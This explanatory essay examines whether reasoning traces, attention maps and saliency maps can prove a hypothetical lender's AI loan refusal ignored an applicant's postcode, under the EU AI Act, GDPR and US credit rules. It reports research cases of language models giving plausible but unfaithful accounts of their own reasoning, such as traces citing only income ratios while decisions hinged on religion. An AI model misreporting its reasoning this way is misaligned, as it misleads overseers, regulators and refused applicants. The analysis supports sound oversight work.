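# Reasoning traces, saliency maps and attention maps as compliance evidence

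## What is submitted as evidence, and to whom

Companies that use artificial intelligence to make decisions about people, such as in lending, increasingly have to show how their systems reach those decisions. The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes some of these duties, and rules on credit and data protection impose others. To meet them, companies sometimes submit material that the model produces or that describes its workings. A *reasoning trace*, also called a chain of thought, is the text that a language model writes before its final answer. An *attention map* is a picture of the weights that the model's attention mechanism uses to mix information from different parts of the input. A *saliency map* is a picture that shows the estimated effect of each part of the input on the output. Here, *artefact* means any of these items that a company submits.

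Researchers often read traces as explanations too. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought and found that about a quarter explicitly treat the trace as a way of interpreting the model. They argue that a trace is not enough for that purpose without further checks. Their count covers research papers, so it doesn't show how often compliance files treat traces the same way.

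### The lender's file

A hypothetical lender has built a system around a language model and uses it, under its own name, to read loan applications and recommend approval or refusal. One applicant asks for a loan with instalments of €410 a month. The form gives a monthly income of €1,900, rent of €850, repayments of €340 on an older loan, and a postcode. The system recommends refusal and an employee confirms it.

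The compliance file on this refusal contains a reasoning trace, an attention map and a saliency map. In the reasoning trace, the model calculates from the household budget that €300 a month is left over, and gives low income as the ground for refusal. The trace does not mention the postcode. The attention map is darkest over the income field. In the saliency map, income has the highest score and the postcode is almost white. The lender's compliance officer has written on the cover sheet that the three together prove the postcode played no part.

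The officer has good reason to care about the postcode, because it can stand in for ethnicity where people of different ethnic backgrounds live in different neighbourhoods. A lender that uses it in lending decisions may then discriminate without asking about ethnicity.

The officer's claim is about the postcode, but the three items in the file agree about income. Their agreement makes the file look persuasive because the items are quite different, yet income can weigh heavily in a decision and the postcode can still change the outcome. *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar case from tests of real models. Two loan applications differed by one sentence on religion, and the model approved one and rejected the other, while the reasoning in its traces was only about the debt-to-income ratio.

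Anyone judging such a file therefore has to decide for which claims, and after which tests, they can rely on each artefact.

### How each artefact comes about

A language model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes how likely each possible next token is, given all the text so far, then picks one and adds it to the text. Many current models generate a stretch of working before the answer. The working is then part of the text from which the model computes the answer, so it can influence the answer, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that it does. The working may also leave out something that mattered, because the application form, including the postcode, is still in the text and the model can draw on it directly at every step.

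A trace may also have changed before it reached the file. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, distinguish between the raw trace as the model generated it, a processed trace that a provider has summarised or filtered, and the explanation that a user sees in an interface or report. They criticise researchers for drawing conclusions from these as if they were interchangeable. A summary can drop hedging, backtracking and self-corrections, and can make the reasoning look more coherent than it was. Their experiments cover only raw traces and the model's internal activity, so they argue this point about summaries without having measured it. The lender's file has no note on which version it holds.

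An attention map shows part of the model's internal computation. The model holds a long list of numbers for every token position. At each layer, the attention mechanism updates each position by blending in information from other positions, and the attention weights set how much each one contributes. Each layer has several attention *heads*, which do this in parallel with different weights. One loan decision therefore produces a very large number of weights, and whoever makes the map has to choose a head and a layer, or some average over them. *Explainability for Large Language Models* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of explanation methods, describes the two usual ways to draw the result, as a heatmap or as lines that connect words. A dark patch over the income field on the heatmap means that the field contributed a lot to the blend, according to the weights chosen for the map.

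Much of an attention map's appeal is that it shows weights the model actually used. These weights measure how much each position contributes to a blend of information. A position can contribute heavily and still change the answer very little, depending on what later layers do with the blend. After the first layer, the income position may also already hold information from elsewhere on the form. Zhao and colleagues report an extensive debate over whether attention weights are suitable for explanation at all.

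To produce a saliency map, an analyst runs a separate procedure on the model that estimates how much each part of the input mattered and gives it a score. In the simplest version, the analyst deletes one field from the application, runs the model again and notes how much the output changes. Another version calculates how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in each part of the input, and a third fits a much simpler model that imitates the original for similar applications.

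The scores depend on choices that the picture does not show. To "remove" an income of €1,900, the analyst might replace it with zero, an average income or a blank, and Zhao and colleagues find no clear rule for choosing. They also point out that deleting inputs one at a time ignores correlations between them. If the lender's postcode and income fields carry overlapping information, deleting the postcode alone may barely change the output, because income still supplies much of the same signal.

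The evidence an analyst can produce also depends on their access to the model. Deleting an input field requires only permission to run the model again, but attention weights and sensitivity calculations require access to its internals. Companies that sell access to proprietary models often withhold these.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

*Faithfulness* is the degree to which an explanation reflects what produced the output, and *plausibility* is the degree to which it convinces a human reader, whether or not it is faithful. This distinction follows Jacovi and Goldberg's *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020).

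Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) examined how the AI company's model Claude added 36 and 59. Two paths worked in parallel. One estimated the rough size of the answer, the other determined its last digit, and together they gave 95. When asked how it had got there, Claude described the school method of carrying the 1. That explanation is plausible but, as far as the tracing shows, unfaithful. An answer like "one part of me guessed roughly how big the number was while another worked out that it ends in 5" would have been far more faithful, but most readers would have found it strange.

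Anthropic's methods capture only a fraction of the computation, even on short inputs, so their account of how the model adds may be incomplete. Anthropic suggests that the model's explanation doesn't match its computation because the model may learn to explain arithmetic from explanations that people wrote, but has to learn to do arithmetic without such help.

The same could easily hold for loans. A human loan officer would give low income as a reason, so a trace that cites low income will sound right whatever the model's decision was based on. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju, 2024) argues that training favours explanations that sound coherent to people, because models learn from large amounts of human writing and developers then reward the responses that human raters prefer. In the paper's invented medical example, a model predicts epilepsy risk and its explanation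 cites white blood cell counts and serotonin levels. This reassures the physician, but the prediction actually depends on the day of the week of the appointment.

*Agentic Web Accessibility Auditing* (2026), a paper on automated checks of websites against accessibility rules, warns that a fluent explanation may persuade an auditor more when it borrows the wording of the rule. This is still a conjecture, but a sensible one, and it would apply to a trace that echoes the lender's own affordability policy. The paper proposes letting the auditor inspect the underlying observation.

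Jacovi and Goldberg think that people cannot spot an unfaithful explanation by reading it closely. People who already understood how the model decided would not need the explanation, so those who judge its quality are judging how plausible it is. Showing that an explanation improves people's work does not establish that it is faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a heatmap that highlights random meaningful words whenever the model is right and random punctuation marks whenever it is wrong. Users would soon trust the maps that highlight words and make better decisions with them, although none of the maps had anything to do with how the model worked.

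Faithfulness is still a matter of degree. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every explanation to lose some information, and they want researchers to ask whether a method is faithful enough for a given model, task or type of input. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), a thesis, calls measuring faithfulness an open problem, because each test relies on a stand-in for the model's hidden process and conclusions can vary across tasks and models. A faithfulness score in a compliance file therefore means little unless the provider names the test used.

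### Event logs and explanations

Compliance files usually also contain logs, which are easy to mistake for explanations. An *event log* records what the system did, whereas an explanation gives the reasons it did so. Article 12 of the AI Act, on the European Commission's site, requires high-risk systems to allow for the "automatic recording of events" over their lifetime. According to *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap*, current logs typically cover inputs, outputs, timestamps, tool calls, model versions and errors. The paper argues that this is too little where people and AI work together, because many serious failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak human oversight.

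For the refused applicant, a log could establish when the application arrived, which version of the model processed it, which fields the model received, what it recommended and who confirmed the refusal. Some of this bears directly on the officer's claim. If the log shows that the lender's software removed the postcode before the form reached the model, then the model did not use that field, and the log is better evidence of this than any heatmap could be. Other fields, such as an employer's address, might still reveal the neighbourhood. If the postcode did reach the model, the log cannot show whether it affected the recommendation.

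*Toward Structured Financial Foundation Models* (2026) notes that records of origin can link a recommendation on a customer's credit limit to dated payments and other evidence, but do not show that any of that evidence was material to the result. To test whether late payments mattered, the paper proposes removing them and seeing how the recommended limit changes.

A stored reasoning trace is both a log entry and an explanation. As a log entry, it can be excellent evidence that the model generated these words, in this order, before it recommended refusal. But the reasons it gives for the recommendation may be unfaithful even if the record is complete and tamper-proof.

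### Who reads the file

The provider's own compliance staff read the evidence first. Under the AI Act, a *provider* develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its name, and a *deployer* uses it professionally. The invented lender is both. Its system is high-risk under the Act, since the European Commission's *Essential Services* page lists credit scoring that merely supports a decision on a consumer loan. Such a system must pass a *conformity assessment*, which shows that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes into use. For credit systems, the Commission's displayed text of Article 43, which does not yet include amendments from July 2026, provides for internal control by the provider, with no outside assessor. So the officer who wrote the cover sheet may work for the only organisation that reads the file before the system starts handling applications.

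*Notified bodies* are independent organisations that carry out conformity assessments when the law requires a third party, as it does for some biometric systems and some products under other EU safety laws. They examine the provider's quality management and technical documentation. The lender's file would not normally go to a notified body.

The evidence may well reach a *market surveillance authority*, the public body that checks systems already on the market or in use. For a regulated lender, Article 74, on the Commission's site, gives this job to the national financial supervisor unless the member state picks another authority. Where its task requires it, the supervisor can go beyond the artefacts the lender selected and get full access to the documentation and to the training, validation and testing data. It can also get the source code, on a reasoned request, if it needs the code to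 assess conformity and if tests based on the data and documentation have been exhausted or proved insufficient. Most of the high-risk obligations will not apply to stand-alone systems, including credit systems, until 2 December 2027, according to the law firm White & Case in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

Lenders, investors and authorities engage external auditors, and what those auditors can see varies a great deal. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026), a study of automated auditors, let the auditors read the model's reasoning because it is useful audit evidence, but concedes that an observer of a real deployment would not see it. *TRUST* (2025) proposes making submission routine through a scheme in which a model's vendor or a customer hands over reasoning traces, and a mix of software, language models and people votes on separate segments. Such a panel could catch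 a step that does not follow from the one before. But if Jacovi and Goldberg are right about human judgement, the people on the panel could not tell by reading a segment whether it reflects what the model computed.

Courts tend to see the file last, and often have a narrower interest in it. A supervisor may want to know whether postcodes affect refusals across thousands of applications, whereas an applicant who sues wants to know about their own. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a judge who receives a prediction that a defendant will reoffend and an explanation, and believes that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. They write that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case there, because the judge's belief has legal consequences for the defendant.

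## What the EU AI Act requires a provider to show

Several articles of the AI Act each require the provider or the deployer to show a different fact, but the Act has no general duty to explain a model. The lender is both provider and deployer, so it has to meet both sets of duties. Its reasoning traces, saliency maps and attention maps are better evidence for some of these facts than for others.

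### When the duties start

The rules for high-risk systems are already law, but they do not bind the lender yet. They were due to apply to credit systems from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the sensitive uses in the Act's Annex III, which include credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, such as medical devices. Secondary sources differ on when the EU adopted the change, but the EU's Official Journal gives 8 July 2026 as the date of signature. The regulation was published on 24 July and entered into force on 27 July.

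The postponement covers the classification of high-risk systems, the requirements for them, and the duties of their providers and deployers. It does not cover the powers of authorities, the penalties or the individual's right to an explanation. The article on conformity assessment was not postponed either, but until December 2027 a credit provider has no binding requirements to assess its system against.

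If a company puts a high-risk system into use before the new date, the Act applies to it only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private lender that launched its system in 2026 and made no significant design changes could keep using it without an AI Act file. Avoiding such changes may be hard for anyone who relies on a supplier's language model, because suppliers retire old models and switching to a new one would seem to be a significant change. The discussion below assumes that the lender's system is recent enough for the rules to apply.

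### Technical documentation

Article 11 (on the European Commission's site) requires the provider to draw up technical documentation before the system goes into use and to keep it up to date. The documentation must "demonstrate that the high-risk AI system complies" with the Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to check this. This duty covers the whole system, but the lender's three artefacts all concern a single refusal, so even flawless ones would leave most of it unmet.

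Annex IV sets out the minimum contents, much of which is plain description, such as the system's purpose, its versions and the origin of its training data. A few items come closer to explanation. The provider has to describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the goal that developers set for the system, and "the relevance of the different parameters". The lender might file its saliency map under this last item. The annex doesn't specify whether "parameters" means factors such as income and rent or the numbers the model learned in training. If it means factors, the map is relevant, but a map for one applicant doesn't describe how the system treats income in general.

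Testing is the most important item for the postcode. The documentation must include the metrics for "potentially discriminatory impacts", test logs, and test reports dated and signed by the people responsible. It must also state the system's accuracy for specific groups of people and identify foreseeable sources of discrimination. To meet these requirements, the lender would need figures from many applications, such as how often the recommendation changes when testers change only the postcode.

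Testing for ethnic discrimination is difficult without data on ethnicity, which data protection law restricts. The Digital Omnibus added Article 4a, which allows providers of high-risk systems to process such data exceptionally, where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient. It must also restrict access, keep the data from other parties, delete it afterwards and record why it was needed. Article 4a was not postponed with other parts of the Act, so that providers can run these tests while they prepare. A lender that did not test for ethnic discrimination will therefore find it hard to argue that data protection law prevented it from doing so.

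Smaller companies can give the Annex IV information on a simplified form, which the Commission has to design. Their documentation must still demonstrate compliance.

### Event records

The second paragraph of Article 12, reproduced in the law firm Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, lists the purposes that the automatic logs must serve: spotting risks and substantial modifications, monitoring the system after launch, and helping the deployer watch how it operates. Article 19 requires the provider to keep the logs it controls for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise, and Article 26 requires the same of the deployer. Financial institutions keep these logs with the records that EU financial services law requires, which may mean keeping them longer.

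These articles require proof that the system records the relevant events and that the company still has the records. None of the lender's pictures helps prove this, but the stored reasoning trace may help a little, as a record of one event.

It is less clear whether the lender has to log traces at all. Article 12 sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition in public places. For other systems, the provider has to work out which events are relevant to the purposes of logging. There is a good argument for including the trace when an employee reads it before confirming a refusal, because without it nobody could later reconstruct what the employee relied on. The log would include whichever version the employee saw, raw or summarised.

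A provider must keep its technical documentation available to authorities for ten years, according to the full amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The minimum period for keeping logs is shorter, so a company that kept its logs only that long could still have a general description of its system years later, but no record of what the system did with a particular application.

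### Interpretable output and correct instructions

Article 13 requires a high-risk system to be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output". The article is about the people who use the system at work, so in the lender's case the evidence must show that its employees can tell what a recommendation to refuse means and how far they can rely on it.

Much of the proof comes from the instructions for use, which must state the system's purpose, its tested accuracy, known circumstances that could create risks and, when appropriate, how well it performs for particular groups. They must also describe the system's ability to provide information relevant to explaining its output, but only "where applicable", which suggests that a system with no explanation feature can still comply.

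A system that does have such a feature faces a stricter standard, because the instructions must be "concise, complete, correct and clear". If the lender's instructions tell employees that the trace gives the reasons for the recommendation, the lender is claiming that the trace is faithful and would need evidence for that claim. The instructions could instead describe the trace as text that the model generates before its recommendation and that may omit factors that influenced the recommendation. That description would be correct without any test of faithfulness, but it would undercut the compliance officer's cover sheet.

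### Human oversight

Article 14 requires the provider to supply the system in a form that lets the people who supervise it understand its capacities and limits, notice when something goes wrong, override its output and stop the system. They must also be able to "correctly interpret" the output, taking into account the interpretation tools available.

Article 14 could be read as implicitly requiring faithful explanations. If the tool is a reasoning trace and the trace omits the influence of the postcode, the employee who relies on it has misunderstood the recommendation. But the article refers to interpreting the *output*. An employee can know that a recommendation to refuse means a high estimated risk of missed payments, and know how often such estimates are wrong, without knowing which inputs produced it. The European Commission's *AI Act* page also says that it is often impossible to find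 out why an AI system made a decision. If Article 14 required a faithful explanation every time, many systems that the Act is meant to regulate could not be sold.

The second reading fits the wording better. Even under that reading, if the lender presents the trace as its interpretation tool, it must prove that employees interpret recommendations correctly more often with the trace than without it, and it cannot do so with a sample trace in the file.

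Article 14 also requires the provider to enable supervisors to "remain aware" of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine recommends. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, doubt that authorities can easily enforce a duty about awareness. They also criticise the Act for putting this duty mainly on providers, because the bias can come from the setting in which people use the system as well as from its design. For example, a provider might put a warning on the screen while the deployer gives each employee only forty seconds per application. The lender is both provider and deployer, so it is responsible for both the design and the setting.

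A fluent trace could make this bias worse by giving employees a reason to agree with the system. The later stage, which checks how reviewers read evidence, should address that problem. Better evidence of oversight would include how long employees spend on each case and how often they overrule the system. If they have confirmed every refusal for a year, the supervisor has reason to question whether they are exercising oversight.

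### No test of faithfulness

No article in the Act mentions reasoning traces, attention maps or saliency maps. The Act also doesn't set a test for whether an explanation is faithful, a minimum faithfulness score or a way to measure faithfulness.

The lender therefore didn't have to submit any of its three artefacts, and a supervisor could not reject the file merely because a saliency map was missing. The lender gets no automatic credit for including one either. Each artefact has to help demonstrate a fact that some article requires, and the provider has to explain the connection. The cover sheet omits this explanation, since it cites no requirement that its conclusion about the postcode is supposed to meet.

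Because of this openness, two lenders can file identical heatmaps, one after months of testing and the other after none. Nothing in the Act requires the filings to show the difference, so a reader has to ask for the tests.

### Internal control and notified bodies

Under *internal control*, the provider does the conformity assessment itself. It checks its own quality management system, compares its technical documentation with the requirements, and checks that the development process and the plan for monitoring the system after launch match the documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity. This is the whole procedure for the lender's credit system. In Article 43, the July amendments rewrote only the paragraph on regulated products, so credit systems still don't need an outside assessor.

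Among the systems listed in Annex III, only biometric systems can require a notified body. Their providers can sometimes avoid using one if they have followed the right technical standards. For AI in regulated products, the manufacturer follows the procedure in the product law, which often involves a notified body.

A notified body can require more evidence or further tests from the provider. If the provider's tests don't satisfy it, it has to run adequate tests itself. As a last resort, and on a reasoned request, it can get access to the trained model and its relevant parameters. If a manufacturer submits a saliency map for an AI system in a medical device, the assessor may therefore be able to recompute the map and try to make it fail. The lender's map gets no such check before launch unless the lender arranges one.

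### Technical standards

The Act's requirements are broad, and *harmonised standards* are supposed to turn them into detailed technical rules. European standards bodies write the standards at the Commission's request, and the Commission publishes a reference to each one in the Official Journal. A provider that follows such a standard gets a *presumption of conformity*, which means authorities assume that it meets the matching legal requirements unless there is evidence that it does not. The European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act* limits this presumption to the requirements covered by the standard, or by the part of it that the provider followed.

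So far there is one such standard, EN 18286. CEN and CENELEC, two of the European standards bodies, announced it in July 2026 as the first to support the Act (*EN 18286 in the Spotlight*, 2026). It became usable for legal purposes on 14 October 2026, after the Official Journal published its reference, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. This is probably why some accounts date the standard to July and others to October.

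EN 18286 covers quality management, the subject of Article 17. *EN 18286 provides a framework for AI quality management* (2026), from the British standards body BSI, describes requirements for setting up, running and continually improving a management system for organisations that provide AI. A lender that followed the standard could show that it has an orderly procedure for tasks such as approving test reports. This would not show that any report was right or that a given trace was faithful.

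Standards on logging, transparency and human oversight would matter more for the artefacts, and the Commission has asked for all three. The logging draft, ISO/IEC 24970, was once ahead of the others. Smith reported in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* that it had reached consensus but was still weeks from a ballot when the quality management draft overtook it in late 2025. When EN 18286 gained a presumption of conformity in October 2026, standards on these three subjects did not yet have one. Until they do, Annex IV requires the provider to describe in detail the solutions it chose instead. That description is a natural place for the lender to explain how it made its saliency map and what checks the map passed.

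### What authorities can obtain

Article 74 gives the supervisor access to documents, data and, if necessary, source code, so the lender has to show that it can provide them. It cannot satisfy such a request by handing over only its best artefacts.

Source code may be less useful than it sounds. A language model's code describes how to run the calculation, but what the model learned is in its numerical parameters. Article 74 mentions source code but, unlike the rules for notified bodies, does not mention the trained model. Authorities may still be able to obtain the model, because general EU law on market surveillance gives them other powers to demand technical information. A supervisor that wants to recompute an attention map should make clear that it needs access to the model itself.

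Under Article 77, as amended in July, equality bodies and other national bodies that protect fundamental rights can also get the documentation through the market surveillance authority. If it is not enough to establish whether there was an infringement, they can ask that authority to organise a technical test of the system. A complaint about postcodes from an applicant the lender refused could lead to such a test. Changing the postcode in a few thousand applications and comparing the decisions would do more to resolve the complaint than a reasoning trace, saliency map or attention map.

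The AI Office, part of the Commission, takes the place of national authorities for some systems, mainly those whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model. The July regulation lets the Office order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". The regulation makes an exception for systems provided by financial institutions under their own supervisors, so the lender will normally deal with its national supervisor. Even where the power applies, the text does not require a reasoning trace, and an "explanation" could be a document or an interview with an engineer.

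### Penalties for misleading information

The Act sets a separate fine for companies that give "incorrect, incomplete or misleading information" to a notified body or a national authority in reply to a request. EdLaw's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*, a legal database's copy of the Act, gives the maximum as €7.5 million or 1% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum for breaching most other duties is €15 million or 3%. For large companies, the limit is whichever amount is higher, and for small and medium-sized ones, whichever is lower. Since July, the lower amount has also applied to companies slightly above that size for these two kinds of fine.

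The model did generate the trace, and the maps may be exactly what the software produced. The risk is the claim on the lender's cover sheet that all three *prove* the postcode played no part. If the lender gives that answer when the supervisor asks how it excluded discrimination, it makes a factual claim that its evidence doesn't support. It would be in more trouble if it had run a test in which the postcode changed the recommendation and had left the result out.

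The Act does not define "misleading", so it is uncertain how authorities will treat an honest overstatement. The lender can easily avoid the problem by writing that the trace does not mention the postcode, that the postcode has a low score on the saliency map, and that nobody has yet tested whether changing the postcode changes the recommendation.

A lender with a turnover of €2 billion can be fined up to €20 million for misleading the supervisor and up to €60 million for breaching its main duties. A company that thinks a persuasive file will hide a serious breach may therefore decide to risk the smaller fine. An authority can pursue the breach as well, but must first discover it, which is another reason to look beyond the artefacts that a company selects.

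### The applicant's right to an explanation

Article 86 gives a person affected by a decision the right to ask the deployer for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in the procedure and of "the main elements of the decision taken". The right applies when the deployer bases the decision on the output of an Annex III system, except those for critical infrastructure, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the person considers that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights.

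For the refused applicant, the lender can establish the system's role fairly easily, using the log to show that the system recommended refusal and an employee confirmed it. The main elements of the decision are harder to establish. The lender would probably take them from the trace and write that the applicant's income was too low. If the postcode was also decisive, that letter would be clear but would mislead the applicant.

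Article 86 does not use the word "accurate", but it is difficult to see how a false explanation could be meaningful when its purpose is to let someone judge whether to challenge a decision. The European consumer organisation BEUC asked for EU guidelines on this point. Its *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) recommends explanations that people can act on and that connect to ways of enforcing their rights. It warns that without such explanations, consumers cannot detect errors or discrimination.

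The article applies only where other EU law doesn't already give the same right. Data protection law gives that right for some automated decisions, including some credit decisions.

Its starting date is also complicated. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gives 2 August 2026, the Act's general application date. But the right covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027. The exemption for older systems also covers deployers and, read literally, applies to Article 86 too. An applicant refused this year would be unwise to rely on the AI Act alone.

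### What the supplier of the language model has to provide

If the lender bought its language model from another company, it may be unable to get some of the evidence. Article 25 addresses this by requiring a written agreement in which the supplier and provider specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The July regulation added fines for breaking this duty, which starts to apply to credit systems in December 2027. A lender that intends to rely on traces would benefit from a contract that guarantees access to the raw ones, since it may otherwise receive only summaries.

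General-purpose models also have their own chapter in the Act and a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025. Unlike the Act, the Code mentions reasoning traces. Its safety and security chapter covers the most capable models. Companies that sign it agree to give independent external evaluators free access to those models and, if available, to their chains of thought. This access is meant for monitoring large-scale risks after release. Evaluators can use it to test whether traces are faithful, but the access itself is not evidence that they are. The lender, as a customer, does not get this access. It also could not rely on its supplier's signature as proof of conformity, because codes of practice give no presumption of conformity, as the European Parliament and Council note in the July regulation.

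### The lender's file, duty by duty

The lender's file helps most with the Act's requirements on explaining a decision to the applicant and least with its requirements on the system as a whole. The table separates bias testing from the rest of the technical documentation because the officer's claim about the postcode falls under bias testing.

| Duty | Fact to be proved | Artefact offered | Does it address that fact? |
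|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation (Article 11, Annex IV) | The system as a whole meets the requirements | All three | Hardly; they concern one refusal |
| Testing for discriminatory impacts (Annex IV) | The lender measured whether recommendations disadvantage particular groups | Saliency map and cover sheet | No; the map scores the postcode in one case and measures no effect on groups |
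| Event records (Articles 12, 19 and 26) | The system records relevant events and the lender keeps the records | Reasoning trace | In part; it is a record of one event if it is the stored original |
| Interpretable output and instructions (Article 13) | Employees can interpret a recommendation, and the instructions are correct | Reasoning trace and both maps | In part; they show what employees could be given, but the instructions are missing |
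| Human oversight (Article 14) | Employees understand the system's limits, interpret its output correctly and can overrule it | Reasoning trace, if the employee saw it | No; it contains nothing about what the employee understood or could do |
| Conformity assessment (Article 43) | The lender checked the system against every requirement before using it | None | No |
| Access for authorities (Article 74) | The lender can hand over documents, data and, if necessary, source code | All three | No; a selection does not replace access |
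| Explanation to the applicant (Article 86) | What role the system played and what the main elements of the decision were | Reasoning trace | Yes for the main elements, but it does not show that the stated reason is the true one |

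## What data protection, credit, auditing and court rules require

The AI Act never explicitly requires explanations to be true. EU data protection law and US credit law come much closer. Under either, a lender that gives a refused applicant a clear but false reason has not met its legal duty, but neither specifies how to prove that a reason is true. Auditing standards and court rules of evidence are more useful for that, because they were written for judging material from an interested party.

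### The Dun & Bradstreet case

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) lets people ask a company what it does with their data. If the company makes automated decisions about them, Article 15(1)(h) also entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The leading ruling on this phrase, in a case that began with a phone contract worth €10 a month, is *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) from the Court of Justice of the EU (CJEU).

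A mobile operator refused a contract to a customer, CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her uncreditworthy. The agency sent her a score and explained that it had given certain socio-demographic data about her equal weight. This explanation was easy to follow but did not match the decision. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit standing was very good.

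An Austrian court had already found in 2019 that the agency had told CK too little. The agency sent her nothing more, but the city authority responsible for enforcing the judgment decided that the agency had done enough. CK sued again, and the Vienna court appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value the agency gave her for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to disclose its scorings from the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check that the explanation was accurate.

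The Court of Justice held that people have a right to a concise, easily understood explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data to reach the result. It did not adopt the list. Neither a bare formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The agency must explain the assessment even if it is complex, and if the real assessment of CK differed from the one she received, the agency must explain the difference.

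The explanation must therefore be both true and understandable. The Vienna court had also asked whether information is meaningful only if the person can use it to check what the decision was based on. The Court of Justice did not include this condition in its answer, so it is unclear whether an applicant has a right to the means of checking the explanation.

### Applying the ruling to a language model

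Dun & Bradstreet used a scoring formula that its staff could look up, whereas a lender can't look up the principles its language model applied. The lender might instead send the applicant the model's reasoning trace, because it is in plain language and agrees with the decision. This agreement is weak evidence that the trace states the principles the model applied, because a model that recommends refusal will usually write reasons for refusal, whatever the recommendation depended on.

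The Court suggested a better option, that a national court could accept an explanation of how far a change in the person's data would have led to a different result. The lender can find this out by changing fields in the application and running it again. It might then tell the applicant that the system would have recommended approval at an income of €2,150, with everything else the same. A supervisor can check this statement by repeating the run.

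The statement about income would not settle the question of the postcode, which needs a run of its own.

The explanation must also let applicants understand which of their data the lender used. If the model received the postcode, the lender arguably has to disclose this even if it believes the postcode had no effect. The trace doesn't mention the postcode, so it would be an incomplete explanation.

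Article 15(1)(h) covers decisions based solely on automated processing, so the lender could object that it doesn't apply because an employee confirms each refusal. In *SCHUFA Holding* (2023), however, the Court held that a credit agency's score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it draws strongly on it. Having an employee confirm whatever the system recommends may therefore not be enough to avoid the duty. A lender that does its own scoring could dispute the parallel, because *SCHUFA* concerned two separate companies, but it would need records showing that its employees really decide.

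### Trade secrets

Dun & Bradstreet refused to tell CK more because it considered the rest a trade secret. Austrian law generally excluded access to personal data where this would compromise a trade secret, but the Court ruled that the GDPR does not allow such a general exclusion. A company that wants to protect a trade secret, or another person's data, must give the information to the supervisory authority or the court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the applicant can see.

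The lender therefore can't end a dispute by pointing out that its supplier's technology is confidential. An authority could examine the full test results while the applicant receives only a summary. The outcome is less clear if the supplier never gave the lender the raw traces, because the Court dealt only with information that a company holds and wants to protect.

### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

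If the lender also did business in the United States, it would have to follow Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. A creditor that refuses an application must state its reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. The statement must be specific and give the principal reasons. Saying only that the applicant missed the required score or did not meet internal policy is not enough.

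The official commentary on Regulation B requires the reasons a creditor discloses to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor with a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. Another part of the commentary requires creditors to disclose the actual reasons even if the applicant may not see how a factor, such as the age of a car, relates to creditworthiness. CDIA, a trade association for consumer data companies, reproduces a passage in which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) cites this requirement.

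Regulation B requires a notice to give the lender's actual principal reasons for refusing credit, even if they seem strange. If the postcode was a principal reason, a notice that cites only income breaches the rule, even if any human loan officer would also have cited income.

In other respects, the US rule requires less than the GDPR. The creditor doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so "length of residence" is enough. The commentary also advises that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. An accurate US notice can therefore leave the applicant with little idea of how the decision was made.

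The commentary accepts several ways of selecting the reasons from a scoring system. In one, the creditor averages the scores on each factor for applicants who scored at or just above the pass mark, then reports the factors on which the refused applicant fell furthest below those averages. This is easy when each factor has its own points, but a language model doesn't award points, so the creditor would need a substitute. It could use a saliency map, which gives every field a score, but it would have to show that those scores identify the factors that actually lowered the applicant's chances.

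When a person makes the decision, the reasons must relate to the factors that person actually reviewed. If a creditor combines scoring with human judgement, the reasons must come from the part of the process that the applicant failed. At the lender, that part seems to be the model's recommendation, unless the employee decided independently.

### The withdrawn consumer-bureau circulars

The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) confirmed that creditors who refused credit based on complex algorithms still had to give specific reasons. In a footnote, the bureau warned that explanation methods applied after a decision only approximate the model, and that creditors must be able to validate the approximation. Under the CFPB's *Circular 2023-03* (2023), creditors could rely on the checklists of reasons in the bureau's sample forms only if the reasons they disclosed were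 specific and were the principal ones.

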